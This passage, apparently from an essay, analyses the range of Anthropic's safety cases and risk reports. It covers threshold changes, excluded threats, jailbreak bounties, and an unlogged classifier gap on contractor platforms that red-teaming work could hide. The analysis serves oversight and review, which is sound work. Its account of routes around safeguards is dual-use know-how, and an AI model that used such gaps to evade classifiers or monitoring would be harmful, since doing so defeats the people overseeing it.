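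Anthropic also does not promise to meet the industry standard, which for novel weapons is safeguards that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to get past reliably. Its own plan is to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ones, called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), to more kinds of use. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* confirms that Anthropic commits to at least these protections whatever its competitors do. But they are the same protections it plans to use against people with basic technical backgrounds, so the plan covers more uses without clearly requiring the safeguards to stop stronger attackers.

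None of the policy's four thresholds concerns cyberattacks. It reserves "catastrophic risk" for harms such as existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems, and leaves other harms to Anthropic's usage policy and other work. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, understands the argument that cyberattacks alone are not catastrophic enough, but finds it odd to leave them out of the core threats. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI sets levels for cyber risk, and in September 2026 it named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the "Critical" level, one step above "High". OpenAI said it would give only a small group of testers access to the model's full cyber abilities, so a reviewer would ask how its stated range deals with the theft of a tester's account.

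A reviewer can check an exclusion against the misuse people actually attempt. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas of harm. These areas include cyber operations, fraud and biological misuse, but only the last of these three has a threshold in the policy. Common misuse may be far from catastrophic, so the omissions don't show that the policy is wrong, but the developer should explain each one. A commentary on the policy, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, proposes that risk reports include a section called "Risks Not Considered", with a reason for leaving out any risk that another major developer lists. A sentence or two would sometimes be enough.

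### Questions to ask of any range

| Question | Fault that a poor answer reveals | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Would the list of attackers and harms be the same if nobody had built the safeguards yet? | The developer drew the range around what its safeguards can stop | A version of the list from before the safeguard tests |
| Who is the most capable person who fits the description of the attacker? | The actor is too weak | The red team's skills, budget and access, compared with that person's |
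| Who has agreed to carry the risk from each excluded attacker? | The exclusion has no owner | Written acceptance from that organisation |
| Does each important term mean the same thing in the threshold, the tests and the conclusion? | A term shifts its meaning | Every definition, with its date |
| Which actors, routes and states did nobody test? | The tests are narrower than the claim | The tests set against the range, line by line |

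### From weapons of mass destruction to eight questions

Anthropic first used its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It called the decision precautionary because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. Anthropic says the protections focused narrowly on certain tasks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The focus has since narrowed. Anthropic's category in its February 2026 risk report is chemical and biological weapons, but it gives priority to biological threats that could cause a pandemic. It reasons that a chemical attacker would have to carry out many smaller attacks to do catastrophic damage, which would give the authorities chances to intervene. Anthropic also pays outsiders up to $45,000 for each new universal jailbreak, but lets them test the model on only eight biological questions.

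Each step has a sensible reason. But the February report concludes that the contribution to catastrophic risk "in this category" is very low, and the category includes chemical weapons. The bounty programme, which has averaged more than 100 active participants a month, provides good evidence about jailbreaks for biology but much weaker evidence about chemistry.

One of the capability tests has a similar gap. In a trial of bioweapons planning, participants had two days to draft a plan, while Anthropic expects a real attempt to take months. Participants using Claude Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet, though every plan contained critical failures. Anthropic did not repeat the trial on Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time of the report, because it reserves such expensive trials for deciding whether a weaker model needs ASL-3 protections.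 This is reasonable for that decision, since Opus 4.6 already had those protections, but the Opus 4 result gives little information about how much harm would follow if someone jailbroke Opus 4.6.

Members of the U.S. House of Representatives raised a similar question about the misconfigured cyber tests in a follow-up letter, asking which period, models and types of test Anthropic's review of past runs covered. Without that information, nobody can tell how much of Anthropic's testing the review leaves unexamined.

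### When the safeguards define the threat

The February report assumes that attackers want the kinds of help covered by Anthropic's "refusal lines", the subjects on which its safeguards block answers. Anthropic adds that these lines are broad, and the assumption may well be true. But it makes the argument partly circular, because both the safeguards and the description of the threat would miss a harmful request outside the lines. A reviewer could ask experts who have not seen the lines to list the help an attacker would want, then count how many items fall outside the lines.

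Anthropic also assumes that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so it worries most about universal jailbreaks that preserve the quality of the answers. It says it isn't confident about this, because someone might get a detailed plan in one session and carry it out without further help. In that case, it would be less confident in its safeguards.

The report's overall risk rating should include this doubt, because a possibility the developer thinks unlikely can still account for much of the expected risk, as with the organised group in the risk calculation.

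### A route that nobody listed

The February report described the people who could use Anthropic's models without the classifiers. A life sciences company had up to 10,000 exemptions, a few hundred other users had their own, and US officials with security clearances could use a separate government product.

The list omitted a much larger group. According to The Next Web's account of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, about 50,000 people had access to the platforms where contractors converse with models and rate their answers. The classifiers did not run on any traffic from these platforms from May 2025 to April 2026 because of a setting meant for internal use. The setting switched off logging as well as blocking, so nobody could see that the safeguard was missing. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and many had no screening that would stop even an attacker with basic skills.

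A small group can add substantially to the risk if no safeguards apply to it. Suppose one person in 100,000 would seek help with a weapon, and the safeguards on a public service with 100 million users stop 99.9% of attempts. The public service would have 1,000 attempts and one success. The 50,000 contractors would average half an attempt and, without safeguards, half a success. They would account for a third of the expected successes despite being only 0.05% as numerous as the public users. Their share would be higher if attackers deliberately sought the work, and Anthropic acknowledges that an attacker could probably have been hired for a red-teaming role.

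Anthropic then used a model, Claude Sonnet 5, to search the old conversations, and it flagged 1,197 of them as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and another 378 came from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

This is reassuring about the 62 but less so about the red-teaming transcripts. Finding nothing concerning in 30 of the 378 transcripts is consistent, at 95% confidence, with up to about 35 concerning ones in the whole set. A red-teaming job would also have given a malicious contractor the best cover, because harmful questions are part of the work. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. That reason again depends on the assumption that attackers need sustained help.

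Anthropic has since written that its February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and has raised its estimate of the risk at that time from very low to low. It also thinks other gaps of this kind are now more likely. Anthropic issued version 3.4 of its policy after discovering the problem, but that version mentions internal tools with fewer restrictions only under the threshold for automated research. A reviewer should ask why they don't also appear under the threshold for non-novel weapons, because the contractors didn't need an advanced model to exploit the gap.

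### When the threshold changes

Anthropic's policy began as a set of if-then commitments, under which the company adds certain safeguards if a model reaches a certain capability. Rewording the "if" can therefore remove a duty even when the model hasn't changed. Version 3.3 of the policy, in May 2026, revised the threshold for novel weapons. The earlier wording below comes from *CB Threat Models*, a summary of an Anthropic system card.

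| | Earlier wording | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Help from the model | It can "significantly help" | It can "functionally substitute" for one of a small number of world-leading specialists |
| Typical attacker | A moderately resourced team backed by experts | A well-resourced team |
| Harm | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

Anthropic says the revision better tracks the threat it is concerned about, and ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that the company calls it a clarification. The new wording widens the range by including less severe harms but narrows it by requiring much more help from the model.

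The Next Web reports Anthropic's view that its models may give relevant attackers significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. They might not have met the old one either, since it required worse harm. Still, a model could meet one threshold but not the other, so the revision is more than a clarification. thezvi accepts that replacing a scarce expert is the main scenario but worries about considering only that one. A model might, for example, make a team's existing experts much faster without replacing anyone.

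A developer that changes a threshold should apply both versions to its current models and publish both results. One clear improvement in the new wording is that it compares the model with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, so companies can't excuse their models by pointing to one another's.

### An exclusion without an owner

In February Anthropic believed that its security would make it difficult for most attackers to steal its weights, "excluding sophisticated insiders and attackers with nation-state backing". The exclusion is honest and probably realistic, but the passage doesn't identify anyone who has accepted the risk from those attackers. For a nuclear plant, the state accepts the risk from the strongest attackers.

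The policy's industry standard for novel weapons calls for security at roughly the fourth of RAND's five levels, but Anthropic says it can't commit to the industry standards on its own. It plans to identify the most worrying routes to such weapons and share them with policymakers, but the public remains exposed to the risk until a government agrees to act on that information.

### Repairing a range with a checklist

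Barrett and colleagues offer a checklist of 19 possible defeaters, or reasons for doubt, grouped into faulty reasoning, uncertainty about the future, incompleteness and cognitive bias. They wrote it for arguments that a model cannot help with cyberattacks, but most entries apply equally well to safeguards against other harms.

In condensed form, the range in Anthropic's February report was roughly this:

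> Non-experts will not get sustained help with biological weapons of pandemic potential through Anthropic's products. The range excludes theft of the weights by sophisticated insiders and attackers with state backing.

Five entries from the checklist raise useful doubts about it.

| Checklist entry | Doubt | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Circularity | The description of the threat relies on the refusal lines | Outside experts list the harmful requests without seeing the lines |
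| Unknown user profiles | Contractors may want to cause harm, or attackers may become contractors | Add both as actors |
| Interdependencies with other systems | One setting may disable both blocking and logging | Add this state, with a limit on how long it may last |
| Confirmation bias | The tests concentrate on sustained help | Test whether one session is enough |
| Equivocation | The conclusion covers chemical weapons, but the bounty tests only biology | Limit the claim, or test both |

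With invented dates and limits, the repaired range might read:

> From 1 October 2026 to 31 March 2027, non-experts in groups of up to five will not get enough help to make a biological weapon of pandemic potential, whether in one session or over months. The range includes customers, contractors, people who become contractors to gain access, and anyone who steals an account from one of them. It also includes faults that disable the classifiers for up to 24 hours. It excludes chemical weapons, which have a separate safety case, and theft of the weights by sophisticated insiders or state-backed attackers. No government has accepted this risk, so the public bears it.

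This claim would have been false if Anthropic had made it in February 2026, when the classifiers had been off for contractors for about nine months. Anyone asked to sign it would have had to check the contractors' platforms, and might have found the fault two months sooner.

The right entries are easy to choose once the incident is known, so this example is only weak evidence that the checklist works. thezvi similarly argues that showing you have dealt with eight named dangers is little evidence that you could deal with a ninth, because you prepared for those eight. A fairer test would use incidents at other companies that occurred after the developer wrote its range. If most of them fall outside the range, the method that produced it probably misses a good deal.

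### Do safety cases encourage one-sided argument?

People who write a safety case for a model their company wants to release know which conclusion they are supposed to reach. Barrett and colleagues call this motivated reasoning. A team might, without being dishonest, choose an unusually difficult test and take the model's failure as proof that it is harmless. Feakins and colleagues discuss a critic, Greenblatt, who thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should focus on collecting evidence instead.

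Barrett and colleagues accept that a safety case's writers will be biased and propose opponents with the opposite bias, as in a court. The writers first look for weaknesses themselves, for example by supposing that the case has failed and asking why. Experts elsewhere in the company then attack the case, and outsiders do so after them. In one review of a missile defence system, outsiders discovered a risk of inadvertent launch. A participant attributed this partly to the fact that the reviewers had no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe.

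The comparison with a court works only if the opponent can obtain evidence and a third party gives the verdict. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether a risk report is adequate, although the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must also approve a report that relies heavily on comparisons with rivals. The policy requires outside review only when a report covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold and the report's public version omits important information. A report on biological weapons could therefore be published without outside review. The trust may request a review, but The Next Web reports that the trust did not request one for the August report.

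Anthropic has sometimes done more than its policy requires. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* with an internal review and an independent one by METR. METR also reviewed the section on automated research in the February 2026 report. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR objected that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it, but had no complaint about how Anthropic presented its evidence. Although the objection concerned research rather than misuse, it identified a gap in the range the argument covered, which more evidence about full automation would not have exposed.

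For the August report, Anthropic also asked one of its own models to check the draft against internal messages, documents and code. In 24 minutes, Claude produced three criticisms, including that one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them, but did not take the time to address them more fully in the report. This is a quick way to find omissions, but it doesn't replace an independent reviewer, because the developer trained the model and chose what it could see.

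Another remedy is to write a separate "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence reviewed and rejected this method, and that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases, not accompany them. Listing defeaters (doubts about the argument) within the safety case can serve much of the same purpose. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether answering a doubt should only restore the original confidence or increase it. Restoring it seems the safer rule, because a developer could otherwise increase confidence by inventing many weak doubts and answering them.

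Putting numbers on the doubts is harder. Barrett and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small model, to simulate 50 experts estimating the probability that each of eight doubts about a cyber safety case would prove justified. Seven of the eight estimates fell between 62% and 73%, including 67% for the doubt that developers have an incentive not to shut a system down. The estimates are too close together to help a reviewer decide which doubt to investigate first, and they don't describe any particular company.

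### Borrowed terms and established methods

AI researchers cite the record of safety cases in industries such as aviation and nuclear power to justify using them for AI. Feakins and colleagues make the broader criticism that this justification fails if developers use the name without the methods behind that record.

In their view, the main difference is timing. Many proposed AI safety cases begin with a finished model and argue that tests found nothing unacceptable. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, not because it did not crash in tests. They also criticise the cyber template by Goemans and colleagues for supporting its claim about novel attacks directly with evidence, without an argument to connect the two.

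They recommend that developers start earlier and use ordinary tools such as a hazard log, which records each danger and what someone must do about it. The developer tries to remove a danger before adding controls, and a named person decides whether to accept the remaining risk. If Anthropic had listed every setting that could disable its classifiers in a hazard log, somebody might have asked who could use the internal setting and whether it also stopped the logging.

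However, these methods don't describe the attacker. In a short example about weapons of mass destruction, Feakins and colleagues trace a model's dangerous knowledge to its training data, then add refusal training and a further safeguard. The example doesn't specify who is asking for help or how hard they will try. A developer that followed it would have a better record of its decisions, but would still need security methods to define the range. Feakins and colleagues also expect many of safety engineering's quantitative methods to work poorly for AI, because models are complex and unpredictable.

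### Who should set the range?

A developer knows its own system best. An outsider who didn't know about the setting that disabled Anthropic's classifiers could hardly have asked about it. A developer can also act quickly. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, far faster than most regulators could revise a rule. Feakins and colleagues add that British safety cases grew out of regulation that sets goals and lets companies decide how to meet them. But Anthropic took 11 months to find its own gap, and one of its quick revisions raised the amount of help a model must give before it counts as dangerous.

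A government knows more about who is planning attacks, and it can require every company to cover the same attackers. This matters because, according to Anthropic's policy, if one developer slows down to add safeguards and the others don't, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. A government also has a better claim to decide how much risk the public should bear, since the public suffers if the range is too narrow. But it may understand little about the model, and it may give in to the industry, as GAO suspected in the case of the vehicle bomb.

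An independent auditor has no model to sell and can compare developers, so it would quickly notice that one company's framework covers cyberattacks and another's doesn't. Anthropic requires its outside reviewers to have relevant expertise, reasons to be candid, and no financial interest in the company or close personal ties to its staff. But it says no well-established organisations or procedures exist for this kind of review. An auditor also has no intelligence service, and it may hesitate to fail developers if it depends on them for income.

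It is probably best to divide the work among the government, the developer and the auditor. The government would set the minimum list of attackers and harms, because that list depends on secret information and on how much risk the public will accept. The developer would add the routes and abnormal states, and could widen the government's list but not shorten it. The auditor would check the result and could reject an exclusion. Anthropic comes close to this view in its policy, which says the industry standards would probably work best if third parties decided which safety arguments are adequate.

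The division would not remove every conflict. A government might keep its list of attackers secret, as the NRC does with the number of attackers a nuclear plant must withstand, and the public would then have to trust the auditor that the range is wide enough. If the government sets no minimum, an auditor can still publish comparisons of what each developer covers, so customers and investors can see which companies have chosen the attackers that are easiest to defend against.
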